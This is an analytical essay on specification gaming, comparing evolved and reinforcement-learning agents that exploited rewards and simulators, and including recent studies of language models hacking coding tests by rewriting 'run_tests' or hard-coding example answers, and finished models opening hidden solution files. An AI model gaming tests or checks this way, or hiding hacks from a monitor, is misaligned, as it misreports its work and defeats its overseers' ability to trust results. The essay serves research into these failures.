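Clark and Amodei had suggested that a small amount of human feedback might have stopped the boat from circling. In 2017, researchers tried to learn the whole reward from people, who watched pairs of short clips and chose the one closer to the goal. One task was to grasp an object with a robotic claw. People saw the scene from a single camera, and the agent learned to place the claw between the camera and the object, so that the claw only appeared to be holding the object. The researchers fixed this by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

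A reward can also depend on several learners at once. PAIRED, a method from 2020, trains a generator to design tasks for two agents and rewards the generator and one of the agents, the "antagonist", for

$$U(\text{antagonist}) - U(\text{protagonist}),$$

where $U$ is an agent's total reward on the task. The difference is meant to pick out tasks that are possible but that the protagonist has not yet mastered. When the developers applied the method to simulated robots, with the generator choosing forces to apply to them, it appeared to push the protagonist harder and make things easier for its partner. This widened the gap and taught the protagonist nothing. The developers never established how the generator told the two apart. It may have recognised them by the situations that each tended to get into.

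### Bugs and missing constraints

The hide-and-seek agents trained by Baker and colleagues at OpenAI produced several exploits. Two teams played in an area simulated with the physics engine MuJoCo, which contained movable boxes, ramps and walls. The hiders had a head start and were rewarded only for hiding, and the seekers were rewarded only for finding them. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019) emphasises that agents had no direct incentive to touch objects or explore. The hiders began using the objects after about 25 million episodes, and the seekers learned to use ramps about 75 million episodes later.

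In an early version, the playing area had no edge. The hiders picked up a wall and ran backwards with it forever, staying out of sight behind it, and the seekers could never win. The developers enclosed the area and added a penalty for going far outside it.

The teams then invented strategies that the developers had hoped for, such as barricading doorways, but they also found further loopholes. Seekers used a ramp to climb onto a box and then "surfed" the box to the hiders' shelter. This worked because the developers had chosen to let agents apply a force to themselves whether or not they were touching the ground. Hiders instead exploited MuJoCo's handling of contact, getting rid of ramps by pushing them into a corner of the area at just the right angle to pass through the wall.

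The StarCraft armies also exploited the software around their game. Jakob Foerster, another of the benchmark's designers, recalls that rewards were rising and training seemed to be going well. When the team watched the battles, they saw that the units had run out of the area in which the learners controlled them. StarCraft's built-in computer player then took over and was good enough to win. The designers changed how the boundary worked so that the built-in player could no longer intervene.

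Dharna and colleagues say in one place that the escape from the battle happened after the designers fixed the shield problem, but Foerster places it in the first experiments, which used no reward shaping. If Foerster is right, removing the shaping reward would have prevented farming shields but not escaping the battle, because the escape also earned the plain reward for winning.

In the FetchPush task, a simulated robot arm has to push a block to a target position on a table. A user reported in 2018 that an arm had learned to move the table instead. The reward depended on the distance between the block and the target, and the block presumably moved with the table. The designers had assumed the table would stay still, but the simulator did not fix it in place.

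### How firmly these cases belong to reinforcement learning

The literature describes all of these agents as reinforcement learners, but often doesn't say which algorithm trained them. OpenAI's post on the boat doesn't name one, and neither do Dharna and colleagues for the StarCraft, claw, Pokémon and hide-and-seek agents. OpenAI's *Ingredients for robotics research* presents the Fetch tasks together with hindsight experience replay, which retrains an agent on its failures as if the result had been the goal. OpenAI combines this method with DDPG, a gradient-based learner. The user who trained the arm that moved the table may well have used this combination, but could have used something else.

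The distinction matters because popular retellings mix cases produced by different methods. They often include a Doom player that learned inside a neural network's imitation of the game, but its designers trained its controller with an evolution strategy. The NetHack competition cases involved hand-written programs. The remaining cases almost certainly involved gradient training, the standard way to train a deep reinforcement learner. They can show that such learners game their rewards, but they are too loosely documented to compare PPO with Q-learning, or either with evolution.

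### Language models trained on coding tasks

In an early case involving a language model, Paul Christiano's team at OpenAI trained a GPT model too hard against a reward model that scored how positive a text was. Descriptions of wedding parties scored extremely well, and the model came to steer every story it was tested on towards a wedding. In one instance it ended the story, inserted a section break and began an unrelated story about a wedding.

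Coding has since become a common setting for studying specification gaming, because tests give an automatic reward and, as the GenProg cases showed, can be weak or open to tampering. The best-documented training runs are in *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026), which used GRPO to train two small models, with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, on medium and hard problems from the programming site LeetCode. It reports 325 completed runs under 33 combinations of settings, or "recipes". Each run had one of two planted loopholes.

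The first loophole let the model replace the tests. The prompt mentioned that a function called "run_tests" would evaluate the solution, but did not show the function. The model could write its own version, and the grader would run it. In the second, the prompt showed a few example tests and the grader accepted any program that passed those. One program for a grid-colouring problem returned the right answers for the three grids in the examples and zero for every other grid. In both cases the reward was

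$$r = 0.5\cdot\mathbf{1}[\text{compiles}] + 3\cdot\mathbf{1}[\text{passes the real tests or the loophole check}].$$

An honest solution and a successful hack therefore earned exactly the same.

Deng and colleagues count hacks differently for the two loopholes. When the model can replace the tests, a correct program still counts as a hack if the model also wrote a "run_tests" that would approve an empty placeholder. For the visible-examples loophole, a program counts as a hack only if it passes every example and fails every hidden test, which excludes many partly correct programs. The prompt for this second loophole also asks for "the most minimalist" code that should pass the examples shown. Hard-coding the answers comes close to fulfilling that request, so exploiting this loophole is weaker evidence that a model is departing from its instructions.

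### When gaming takes over during training

Deng and colleagues wanted to know when hacking becomes dominant. Let $H_t$ be the share of answers at training step $t$ that are hacks. They define the onset as

$$t_{50} = \min\{t : H_t \ge 0.5\},$$

the first step at which at least half the answers are hacks. One might expect a model that hacks more often before training to reach this point sooner, and Deng and colleagues cite earlier work in which the initial rate was informative. In their own runs it was not enough. Some models with a higher initial rate took substantially longer to reach the onset, and some that hardly hacked at first found the loophole and quickly amplified it.

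When the examples were visible, the most common kind of program that passed only the examples was at first an honest but wrong attempt. Clear hard-coding was much rarer, but hard-coding eventually dominated. A count of suspicious answers before training would therefore have included mostly honest mistakes rather than the hard-coding that later took over.

The onset of hacking also came at very different times when the same starting model was trained with different recipes. Sampling more answers per problem made it earlier. Training can reinforce a hack only after sampling one, and a larger group of answers is more likely to contain one. If each answer has probability $p$ of being a hack, a group of $G$ answers contains at least one with probability $1-(1-p)^G$. For $p = 1\%$, this is about 15% with 16 answers and 47% with 64.

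The order of the problems mattered too. Training on easy problems first, a common practice, led to an earlier onset than many other orders. Deng and colleagues suggest that this leaves the hard problems until late in training, where correct answers are rare and offer little competition to a hack. GRPO's arithmetic makes the point concrete. Suppose that all $G$ answers to a problem compile and that $k$ of them earn the full reward. GRPO's normalisation then gives each of the $k$ an advantage of

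$$\sqrt{\frac{G-k}{k}}.$$

In a group of 16 answers, a hack gets an advantage of 1 if seven correct answers also earn full reward, and 3.9 if the other fifteen all fail. The hack therefore gets nearly four times as much reinforcement on a problem the model can't yet solve.

Chance also played a large part. Repeated runs of one recipe differed so much that the median onset of five real runs missed the median of five others by 24% on average. Deng and colleagues did better with SimHack, a simulator that ignores the network's weights. For each problem it tracks only the probabilities $S_t$ of a correct answer, a hack or something else. It updates them from the batch of sampled answers $B_t$ by, in simplified form,

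$$S_{t+1} \propto \alpha(B_t)\odot S_t + \beta(B_t).$$

The factor $\alpha$ strengthens or weakens a problem's existing tendencies, and $\beta$ adds new ones, including hacks that spread from other problems. Fitted to ten runs of the smaller model, SimHack predicted the median onset for eight recipes on the larger one with an average error of 11%.

The starting rate is still informative when combined with the recipe, because the simulator needs the initial probabilities as an input. Deng and colleagues used SimHack to choose four new problem orders, then trained models on them. The real onset came 97% later on average than with four ordinary orders, and the models solved slightly more problems legitimately before it. A learning rate less than half the usual one may have prevented the takeover for the length of the runs. The predicted and real onsets for that recipe match exactly, which would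 happen if no run reached 50%, because Deng and colleagues assign such runs the final step as their onset.

### How often finished models use a loophole

The rates in these runs come from small models that had a planted loophole and thousands of chances to learn it. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, measured something closer to ordinary use. They gave twelve finished models text games such as Wordle and a set of files containing planted loopholes, and software recorded whether a model used one. Each model played a sequence of three games five times in each environment. A sequence counted as hacked if it contained any hack.

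| Planted loophole | What counted as using it | Average rate | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden solution | Reading the file with the answer | 12.7% | 0–56.3% |
| Bug in the game's code | Exploiting the bug | 34.8% | 8–50% |
| Opponent's instructions | Reading them | 17.5% | 0–60% |
| Opponent's input | Writing text into it | 3.8% | 0–31.4% |

The average over all four was 17.2%, with GPT-5.4 lowest at 8.5% and Grok 4.1 Fast highest at 28.5%. A low rate on one loophole did not predict a low rate on another. GPT-5.4, for example, never opened the hidden solution but exploited the bug in 28% of sequences. The estimates are rough. Only five games had a planted bug, so each model's rate for that loophole is based on at most 25 sequences. Opening the solution file also counted as a hack whatever the model did next, so the counts may include some models that were only looking around.

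In further tests on five of the models, hacking generally became more frequent as the games got harder. Explicitly forbidding it reduced the rate but did not eliminate it. When three models played ten games of Wordle in a row with the earlier games in context, a model that had hacked once almost always hacked again. The earlier hack was part of the text the model was continuing. Training could not have caused the repetition, since the weights did not change between games.

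Roth and colleagues tested products that had gone through pretraining, instruction training and reinforcement learning, so the rates they report cannot be attributed to reinforcement learning alone. Several of the developers have since released stronger models. Deng and colleagues cite an August 2026 report from Anthropic that reward hacks and loopholes in training environments had begun to outpace efforts to filter or fix them. This suggests that the problem is common in commercial training, but does not show how often it occurs. Penalising hacks that a monitor detects may teach the model to hide them from the monitor.

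### Recurring causes

Many of these exploits began with a reward that was too rare to learn from. An untrained agent almost never wins NetHack or earns the first badge in *Pokémon*, so researchers rewarded more frequent events, and the agent pursued those. Each added reward can introduce another loophole. A higher rate of gaming in reinforcement learning could therefore come partly from how people set up hard tasks for it.

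Agents found exploits even in environments built on MuJoCo, StarCraft II, Minecraft and NetHack, which all had many users already. In several cases, the fault was in a thin layer of newer code that connected the game to the learner: the boundary of the StarCraft battles, the inventory check in Minecraft, and the test for the Oracle in NetHack. Players never use that code, so years of play had not exposed its faults. The evolved robots that climbed walls in *NERO*, by contrast, exploited the game engine itself.

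Each repair usually fixed only one exploit. Raising the novelty threshold was enough in *Pokémon*, but enclosing the hide-and-seek arena only stopped the hiders from running away, and the agents later exploited the faults in movement and contact. Developers also had to notice an exploit before they could fix it, and the score seldom helped. Foerster's team saw rewards rising as expected and discovered that the units had left only by watching the battles.

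Rewards for controlling real equipment can also omit constraints. When DeepMind and Swiss physicists trained a controller for the magnetic coils of a fusion reactor, it kept the plasma stable by using coils intended for another purpose. This put heavy mechanical strain on the machine, which the reward did not account for. The physicists were impressed but asked the team not to use the coils this way again. The team removed those coils from the controller's actions and retrained it.

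## What the collections of examples can and cannot show

Stories such as the falling creatures and the circling boat circulate mainly through three collections, which together cover both evolution and reinforcement learning. A careful count gives almost equal numbers of cases for the two, but even a lopsided count would not show which kind of training leads to specification gaming more often.

### How the collectors found their cases

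Lehman and colleagues sent a call for anecdotes to digital-evolution mailing lists and received 90 submissions. They chose 32 for a "greatest hits" collection and made the contributors of those stories co-authors. The accounts therefore come from people who ran the experiments, but all from one field. Not all 32 are exploits, since two of the collection's four categories cover evolution that did better than expected and evolved solutions that resemble ones found in nature.

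Victoria Krakovna of Google DeepMind began a public list of specification gaming in April 2018 with 30 examples. Krakovna merged lists kept by Gwern Branwen, Catherine Olsson, Alex Irpan and others, and added a form for anyone to submit more. By April 2020, Krakovna and colleagues put the total at around 60. The list is meant for behaviours that are "clearly hacks, not just suboptimal solutions". The evidence for its entries varies widely, from journal articles to YouTube videos, a software bug report and a comment on Hacker News.

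For their 2026 collection of 26 anecdotes, Dharna and colleagues posted a call to their own networks and on social media. They also approached researchers who had told them stories before, for instance "over drinks at a conference". In the call, they asked for cases in which AI surprised its creators, "especially if it could be seen as unsafe". They promised to cover all of AI, not just evolution, and in particular "the most powerful methods", including deep reinforcement learning.

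Ten of the 26 anecdotes come from the public record, and Dharna and colleagues count the other 16 as new, though a new account can describe an event that was already known. One of the 16 concerns CycleGAN, an image translator that hid the details of an aerial photograph in the map it generated from the photograph. The researchers who discovered this published it in 2017, and it was already on Krakovna's list.

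The three collections share authors and cases, so they are not independent evidence. A case's appearance in all three mostly shows that it is a good story. Lehman and Jeff Clune led the first collection and co-wrote the third, and Krakovna is also an author of the third. *Specification Gaming Examples*, a copy of Krakovna's list whose newest entry is from 2021, has 62 entries, 14 of which trace back to Lehman and colleagues. At least six of the 26 anecdotes in the 2026 collection were already on Krakovna's list.

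### Labels that mislead

A later copy of the list circulates under the title *Goal Misgeneralisation*, the name of a related kind of failure. It is undated, but its newest entries are from 2023, and it gives a training method for almost every case. Of its 69 entries, 26 have some kind of evolutionary label, 24 are marked as reinforcement learning, 5 as reward modeling, 7 as language models, and 7 as something else or unknown. Evolution has slightly more entries than reinforcement learning, but several of the labels are wrong, and others describe the type of system rather than how it learned.

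The Doom agent is the clearest error. In *World Models* (2018), David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber built an imitation of the game from two networks, one that compressed each frame into a short code and one that predicted how the code would change. They trained a tiny third network, the controller, to survive inside the imitation. It learned to move in ways that sometimes kept the monsters from firing at all, and that put out fireballs as they formed. Neither trick works in the real game. The controller could also read the predicting network's hidden state, which Ha and Schmidhuber compare to seeing the game engine's memory.

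The 2023 copy lists this example under reinforcement learning, but an evolved controller found the exploit. The controller was the part trained to score in the game, and Dharna and colleagues report that Ha and Schmidhuber trained it with CMA-ES, an evolution strategy that also adapts the shape of the distribution from which it draws its noisy copies. The two networks that imitated the game were trained to predict it.

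The mistake is easy to make because "reinforcement learning" refers to both a problem and a family of algorithms. Anyone who trains an agent by trial and error on rewards is working on a reinforcement learning problem, even if they use an evolutionary algorithm.

The vibrating soccer robot may be a second case of this. It was rewarded for touching the ball, so it learned to go to the ball and vibrate against it, making contact as fast as possible. A 1999 paper by Ng and colleagues on reward shaping in reinforcement learning made the story famous, and *Specification Gaming Examples* credits it to them alone. The later copy credits "Andrew and Teller", as cited by Ng and colleagues. These are almost certainly David Andre and Astro Teller, who used genetic programming to evolve a team for the 1998 RoboCup soccer competition. If the vibrating player belonged to that project, it was an evolved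 agent. The credit line doesn't establish that it did, so the robot is best left unclassified.

The collections do not always make clear which method produced a case. An essay by Krakovna and colleagues, mostly about reinforcement learners, includes the simulated robot that hooked its legs together and slid, but the list describes it as an evolved creature. Eurisko, a program from the early 1980s, is listed twice as a "genetic algorithm", although it used explicit rules of thumb to invent and revise other rules. The later copy of the list also omits some useful details. In the 2021 copy, the hide-and-seek agents are listed as using PPO, and the arm that moved the table as using hindsight experience replay.

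### A stricter count

It is fairer to ignore the labels and compare the examples by whether training used the score to update a network by backpropagation or to select among whole candidates.

This rule moves the Doom agent to evolution and all five "reward modeling" entries to reinforcement learning, since those five agents trained on a reward that another network had learned from people. It also moves three other entries to reinforcement learning: a text generator whose programmers accidentally flipped the sign of its reward, a summariser trained on a standard automatic score, and an image generator that produced the words "five tigers" instead of depicting five tigers.

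Twenty entries fit neither group or are too unclear to place. Seven of these have the reinforcement learning label:

- the soccer robot;
- a simulated bicycle from 1998 and a line-following robot from 2004, for which neither copy mentions a neural network;
- two agents that chose actions by planning with a learned model of their environment;
- Go-Explore, which explores a game by returning to promising earlier states;
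- a long-legged walker, whose training perturbed the weights of a population of agents.

The other thirteen are the two Eurisko entries, five language models whose behaviour may have little to do with training on a reward, and six systems of various kinds, including CycleGAN.

| Entries in the 2023 copy | Evolutionary | Gradient-trained reinforcement learning | Neither or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
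| By the list's own labels | 26 | 24 | 19 |
| By how training used the score | 25 | 24 | 20 |
| Separate projects | 21 | 21 | – |
| Score exploits | 5 | 18 | – |
| Simulator exploits | 14 | 4 | – |
| Exploits hard to place | 6 | 2 | – |

The table includes a row for projects because the list has no fixed rule for what counts as one entry. Sims's creatures have three entries and GenProg has two, while the hide-and-seek agents have one entry that covers four different exploits. The two groups are nearly tied by number of entries and exactly tied when each project is counted once.

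The two groups differ much more in what they exploited. In most of the evolutionary cases, the agents exploited a bug or a missing constraint in the environment, while in most of the reinforcement learning cases they exploited a flaw in the reward. Some of these judgements could go the other way. For example, the agent that made a key reappear in the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* was using either a fault in the emulator or, as a note in the 2021 copy suggests, an intended feature of the game. In other unclear cases, agents exploited real hardware or the scoring machinery. But even if every unclear evolutionary case were a score exploit, such exploits would make up only 11 of the 25 evolutionary cases, compared with at least 18 of the 24 reinforcement learning cases.

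This is not evidence of a difference between the algorithms, because the two groups were trained in different environments and on different kinds of reward. Ten of the 24 reinforcement learners played commercial video games, where the code has had years of use and the points were designed for human players. At least seven, including four of those ten, trained on a learned reward, which can have flaws of its own. Many of the evolutionary experiments ran in home-made simulators, and some let evolution redesign the body. Agents trained in an untested physics engine will tend to exploit flaws in the simulator, whatever the optimizer.

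The periods hardly overlap either. All 24 reinforcement learning cases date from 2016 to 2023, while at least 18 of the 25 evolutionary ones are from before 2016. The later copy has nine entries that the 2021 copy lacks, and none of them is an evolved system. It is much more likely that fewer people were using evolution, or that those who were had stopped submitting examples, than that evolved systems had stopped gaming their objectives.

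### The missing denominator

None of the collections records how many times people trained an agent and nothing odd happened. In an invented example, 5% of both evolutionary and reinforcement learning runs produce an exploit. If researchers carry out 10,000 evolutionary runs and report 10% of the exploits, they publish 50 cases. If they carry out 100,000 reinforcement learning runs and report 1% of the exploits, they also publish 50 cases, even though those runs produced ten times as many exploits.

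The rates and the counts are both equal in this example only because of the numbers chosen. If researchers reported 10% of the exploits in both fields, 50 reported cases from 100,000 reinforcement learning runs would mean that only 0.5% of those runs had produced an exploit. Evolution would then be ten times more prone to gaming, but the published list would look the same.

In general, if $N$ is the number of runs, $p$ the share with an exploit and $r$ the share of exploits that reach a list, the list will have about $C = Npr$ cases. For evolution (E) and reinforcement learning (R), the quantity of interest is

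$$\frac{p_E}{p_R} = \frac{C_E}{C_R}\cdot\frac{N_R}{N_E}\cdot\frac{r_R}{r_E}.$$

The stricter count gives 25/24 for the first factor on the right, which is close to 1, so the answer depends on the other two factors, and nobody knows the value of either. Far more people have trained reinforcement learners than evolved controllers in recent years, so $N_R/N_E$ may well be large. On its own, a large ratio would mean that evolution produces specification gaming more often, but a low enough reporting rate for reinforcement learning would cancel that difference.

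The reporting rate depends on how often people notice an exploit, think it worth reporting, and get it accepted by a collector. Only the last step has a published figure, and only for one collection. Lehman and colleagues kept 32 of 90 submissions, counting happy surprises as well as exploits.

It is not obvious what should count as a run. One evolutionary run may score hundreds of thousands of candidates, and one reinforcement learning run may last for millions of episodes. Which family games its specification more often could depend on whether the rate is per project, per run or per episode. Qi and colleagues started from a fixed set of 105 defects and checked what happened to each, so they could measure how often GenProg's repairs were not real fixes. A collection of anecdotes has no such starting set from which to calculate a rate.

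### What gets told

The examples in all three collections were chosen for something other than how often they occur. Lehman and colleagues define surprise as an outcome that differs significantly from what the experimenter expected, and they stress that it is subjective. Dharna and colleagues sent contributors a sample anecdote to show, among other things, the "surprise factor" they wanted. An exploit that everyone expected is therefore unlikely to appear, however common it is.

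Which examples get reported changes over time. A robot that exploits a loophole in its reward function is more interesting when the behaviour is new. Dharna and colleagues write that most experienced developers now expect reward functions to have such loopholes. If so, a developer who finds one today has less reason to report it, and a list of examples could stop growing even as the behaviour became more common.

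Many exploits are never published. Lehman and colleagues write that researchers treat them as obstacles ("Bugs are fixed, experiments are refocused") and report the version that worked. They add that most of the stories they collected had spread only by word of mouth, at conferences and within research groups. The stories that survive years of retelling are probably the funnier ones, such as a creature that somersaults instead of walking. A controller that gains 2% from a rounding error makes a dull video and may never have been noticed.

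Some of these filters favour evolutionary examples, and others favour examples from reinforcement learning. Much of the evolutionary evidence circulated only as gossip for years before anyone collected it, which suggests that many cases were lost. Reinforcement learning became popular at about the time that people worried about AI safety began looking for such cases, and from 2018 they could submit them through a form. That should have raised its reporting rate. But commercial developers now do a great deal of reinforcement learning and have little reason to publish their failed runs. It is hard to say which family is over-represented overall.

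The collections are much better evidence that evolution and gradient-based reinforcement learning can each produce specification gaming. One well-documented case of each would be enough to show this, and both have many. The collections also make it hard to believe that designers can close every loophole in advance. A designer would have had to think of dozens, even though each one looks obvious once explained.

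### Are reinforcement learners "exceptionally prone"?

Dharna and colleagues call models trained with reinforcement learning "exceptionally prone" to hacking their objectives, and cite three works. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* is a 2016 paper that sets out research problems. The essay by Krakovna and colleagues attributes these behaviours to misspecified tasks "rather than any flaw in the RL algorithm". The third, a 2023 paper, describes agents that learned to beat superhuman Go programs by exploiting their weaknesses. These works give reason to think that reinforcement learners exploit flaws in their tasks or opponents, but they don't compare how often reinforcement learners and evolved agents do so.

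The anecdotes don't provide the comparison. By the same rule as before, about 19 of the 26 involve specification gaming, and the others are successes such as AlphaGo's or oddities such as a language model remarking that it was probably being tested. Of the 19, 11 come from gradient-trained reinforcement learning, 5 from evolutionary search, and 1 from a hybrid of the two, a humanoid that slid along on its hips. The other two are neither. One would expect a majority for reinforcement learning, because the call for anecdotes named it explicitly and the paper is a sequel to a collection of stories about evolution. If anything, five evolutionary cases is more than one would expect. They include the Doom agent, a circuit that was supposed to oscillate but picked up radio signals from nearby computers, and three systems that evolved text or code with the help of language models.

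A more charitable reading is that the sentence may mean only that reinforcement learning is exceptional compared with supervised learning. It comes just after a passage on models that learn from vast amounts of internet data by supervised learning, in which the training data provide the outputs to copy. The comparison is quite plausible, since an agent that learns by trial and error can stumble into situations its designers never considered, and a model that copies examples has much less opportunity to. But evolution works by trial and error too, so on this reading the claim doesn't separate reinforcement learners from evolved agents. This reading also fits better with the paper's discussion, which concludes from the recurrence of similar exploits that reward hacking is "not specific to a particular optimization algorithm".

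One contributor to the collection, Alex Novikov, compares the kinds of things being optimized rather than the optimizers. Novikov worked on FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that evolves programs in much the same way as AlphaEvolve. FunSearch once found where the correct answer was stored in the computer's memory and altered it to make the task easier. Novikov thinks asking a language model for code that will be run is "particularly prone to reward hacking", probably more so than evolving "more restricted classes of objects". This is a practitioner's impression, not a measurement, but it agrees with what happened with GenProg and AlphaEvolve.

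## Similar exploits found by both kinds of training

If an evolved agent and a gradient-trained agent find the same loophole in the same task, the exploit probably has more to do with the task than with the optimizer. The best candidates for such matches come from Atari games, simulated robots that move without using their feet, and agents that can change their own bodies. However, most of these pairs differ in much more than the optimizer, and both agents that grew tall bodies were evolved.

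### The scoring bug in Q*bert

In Q*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of platforms and finishes a level by changing the colour of all of them. Chrabaszcz and colleagues trained agents on Q*bert and seven other Atari games, using both their canonical evolution strategy and their own version of OpenAI-ES. They ran each method three times per game, then tested each run's final network in 30 test games, each starting with a random number of idle steps, up to 30.

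| Average Q*bert score after full training | Best run | Middle run | Worst run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canonical evolution strategy | 263,242 | 16,673 | 5,137 |
| OpenAI-ES | 12,775 | 5,075 | 4,300 |

The best canonical run found a bug in Q*bert. Its agent finishes the first level and then hops around, apparently at random. The platforms blink and the agent rapidly gains points until time runs out, while the game never moves on to the second level. Lehman and colleagues report that even the original developers, who had worked on a different version, did not know about this bug.

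The agent could not trigger the bug reliably. In 22 of the 30 test games it got a low score, and the average is what one would expect if the other eight games each brought in nearly a million points:

$$\frac{8}{30}\times 980{,}000 \approx 261{,}000.$$

The network was the same in all 30 games and always took the action it rated highest, so the difference came from the idle steps at the start.

The bug also took a long time to show up in the scores. Chrabaszcz and colleagues saved each run's network no later than a fifth of the way through training, to compare it with the original OpenAI-ES results. At that point, no run of either method averaged more than 8,275 points. If they had stopped training there, they would have missed the million-point exploit.

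The table is very weak evidence that the canonical strategy is more prone to exploiting bugs than OpenAI-ES. If the two methods were equally likely to find the bug and exactly one of the six runs found it, that run would be a canonical one half the time.

I expect a gradient-trained agent could find the bug too, but there seems to be no published report of one doing so.

 

The deep Q-learning agents in *ConQUR* (2020) averaged between about 8,600 and 15,200 points on Q*bert, far too few for the bug to have contributed much. Stronger agents could have used it without anyone noticing, since readers can't tell from a table of scores how an agent earned its points.

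### Losing lives on purpose

Canonical ES found a second exploit in Q*bert, in which the agent stops trying to complete the level. It waits until an enemy is right next to it and jumps off the platform. The enemy follows and dies, and the agent collects the points and repeats the cycle.

Two of the training settings encouraged this. First, Chrabaszcz and colleagues used the game's points unaltered. Much Atari reinforcement learning clips rewards instead. DQN's designers, for instance, counted every gain as 1 and every loss as −1. With clipping, killing an enemy earns no more than colouring one platform, which takes a single hop. Chrabaszcz and colleagues connect unclipped rewards with agents that neglect the main objective. In the game Alien, for example, their agent picked up an item that made it invincible, then went to where enemies appear and collected points for killing each new one.

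The second setting let an episode continue after the agent died, so that agents could learn strategies spanning several lives. Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019) point out in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* that DQN and two of its successors, Rainbow and IQN, end a training episode at the first lost life. An agent trained that way would get the points for one kill and nothing afterwards, so it could not learn the loop.

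That argument only works if the agent loses a life by jumping, and the two published accounts disagree on whether it does. Chrabaszcz and colleagues write that the agent loses a life and that the kill earns enough points to win it back. Lehman and colleagues, who include two of the same researchers, later wrote that a known bug stops the game from counting the jump as a lost life. If the later account is right, ending episodes at the first lost life would not have broken the loop. Clipping would still have weakened the agent's incentive to repeat the jump.

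Gradient-trained agents also sacrifice lives when the set-up allows it. *First return, then explore* (2020) describes a version of Go-Explore that trains a network to return to promising places in a game. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, losing a life carried no penalty, so the agent learned to die to get past hazards or back to a room's entrance more quickly. As a result, it often reached the last room of a level with no lives left, and a bug in the emulator then kept it from going further. The researchers ended each episode at the first death, which avoided the bug and made dying useless as a shortcut.

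Reward clipping can encourage exploits as well as prevent them. *Specification Gaming Examples* includes an agent from Toromanoff and colleagues' experiments that stayed on the first floor in Elevator Action and repeatedly killed the first enemy for a small reward. Toromanoff and colleagues used Rainbow's settings for everything their benchmark did not specify, presumably including reward clipping. With clipping, a small reward counts as much as a large one, so the agent has less reason to leave the first floor.

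### Montezuma's Revenge

The best-known exploit by a gradient-trained agent in Montezuma's Revenge may be an intended feature of the game. *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (2018) used PPO to train an agent from one recorded game of about 15 minutes. The agent beat the recording's score of 71,500, partly by waiting for a key to reappear and then taking a different route. *Specification Gaming Examples* attributes the key's reappearance to a flaw in the emulator but adds that it may be intentional. The researchers who trained the agent call it a feature of the game they had not known about.

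The reappearing key does let an agent score more points from a real bug. In the middle room of each level, an agent can jump from a rope towards a platform patrolled by a rolling skull. If it is carrying a key when it touches the platform, the game takes the key and awards points. The agent can then return to the first room, wait for another key and repeat this forever. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026) reports this bug, which a tree search found while exploring the game.

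Another bug lets a player stay in the treasure room at the end of a level and keep collecting points after the game should have moved on. *Go-Explore* (2019) found it with a search that returns to promising earlier states and explores from there with random actions. In 51 of the 57 runs that solved the first level, the best trajectory exploited the bug. The researchers removed such trajectories before training a network on the results, so the network could not learn the exploit from them.

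Each search found its bug through random exploration and a rule that keeps high scores, without evolving or training a policy. Random search was similarly enough to produce false repairs in the GenProg comparison.

The gradient-trained agent in *Expert-augmented actor-critic for ViZDoom and Montezumas Revenge* (2018) learned from its own rewards and from 14 recorded expert games. In some test games it exploited a bug that the researchers believed nobody had reported, and it scored as many as 804,900 points. This is the closest match to the Q*bert case, because both agents were trained on Atari points and found a bug that yielded hundreds of thousands of them, but triggered it only some of the time.

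Chrabaszcz and colleagues included the games in which their agent exploited the bug in their Q*bert average, whereas the actor-critic's developers excluded theirs. The headline scores therefore reflect the evolved agent's exploit but not the gradient-trained agent's. *Specification Gaming Examples* lists both Q*bert exploits and the disputed key, but apparently not the actor-critic's bug.

### Walking without feet

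The robots that moved without using their feet came from quality-diversity search, which looks for the best solution of each kind instead of a single best solution overall. MAP-Elites, the best-known version, divides the possible behaviours into the cells of a grid. It mutates a stored solution, tests the result, and stores it in the cell that matches its behaviour if that cell is empty or holds a worse solution.

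Antoine Cully and colleagues used MAP-Elites to build up a collection of gaits for a six-legged robot, so that the robot could quickly find one that still worked after it was damaged. They described each gait by the fraction of time that each foot spent on the ground:

$$m_i = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\delta_i(s_t),$$

where $\delta_i(s_t)$ is 1 if foot $i$ is touching the ground at step $t$ and 0 otherwise. They expected the cell with all six fractions at zero to stay empty. MAP-Elites filled it with a robot that flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. The flip itself did not count against the robot, because the measurement ignored the first few tenths of a second.

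Whether this is specification gaming is debatable. Lehman and colleagues classify it as a valid solution that exceeded expectations rather than an exploit. A robot with damaged feet might well need such a gait.

The humanoid that slid along on its hips came from an algorithm called PPGA, which Batra, Fontaine and colleagues (2023), in *Proximal Policy Gradient Arborescence for Quality Diversity Reinforcement Learning*, built by combining quality-diversity search with PPO. PPGA starts from one network with weights $\theta$. PPO estimates three directions in which to change the weights: $g_0$ raises the reward for moving forward, and $g_1$ and $g_2$ raise the time that the left and right foot spend on the ground. An evolution strategy then draws random coefficients $c$ and uses them to create a set of new networks,

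$$\theta_i = \theta + c_{i0}\,g_0 + c_{i1}\,g_1 + c_{i2}\,g_2 .$$

Negative values of $c_{i1}$ and $c_{i2}$ produce networks that keep the feet off the ground more. PPGA tests each network, places it in a grid by foot contact, and shifts the coefficients towards combinations that improved the grid. It is therefore a hybrid in which backpropagation supplies the directions and an evolution strategy determines how to mix them.

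Humanoid simulations normally end a trial when the torso drops below a certain height. When Batra and colleagues removed this cutoff, the humanoid immediately fell over and learned to push itself along with its hips, keeping its torso and hands in the air and its feet almost entirely off the ground.

The two robots that Dharna and colleagues present as evidence that reinforcement learning and evolution routinely find similar exploits both came from searches that used a grid based on foot contact. The grid rewarded finding gaits with no foot contact. A gait also had to beat only the others in its own cell, so sliding could survive even if it was much slower than running. Ordinary PPO maximizes only total reward, so it would learn to slide only if sliding earned more than the other gaits it could find. The two robots show what happens when researchers reward every level of foot contact, but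 they are little evidence of whether PPO alone would discover sliding.

### Tall bodies

Sims's creatures grew tall and fell over to gain speed, and a simulated walker did something similar more than twenty years later. Ha (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning for Improving Agent Design*, let a two-legged walker learn the dimensions of its legs together with the weights of its controller. When the walker's body had no limits, the search usually grew long rear legs first, which let the walker tumble further along the course. When the search could scale the parts more freely, it found an extremely tall walker that fell over and landed at the exit.

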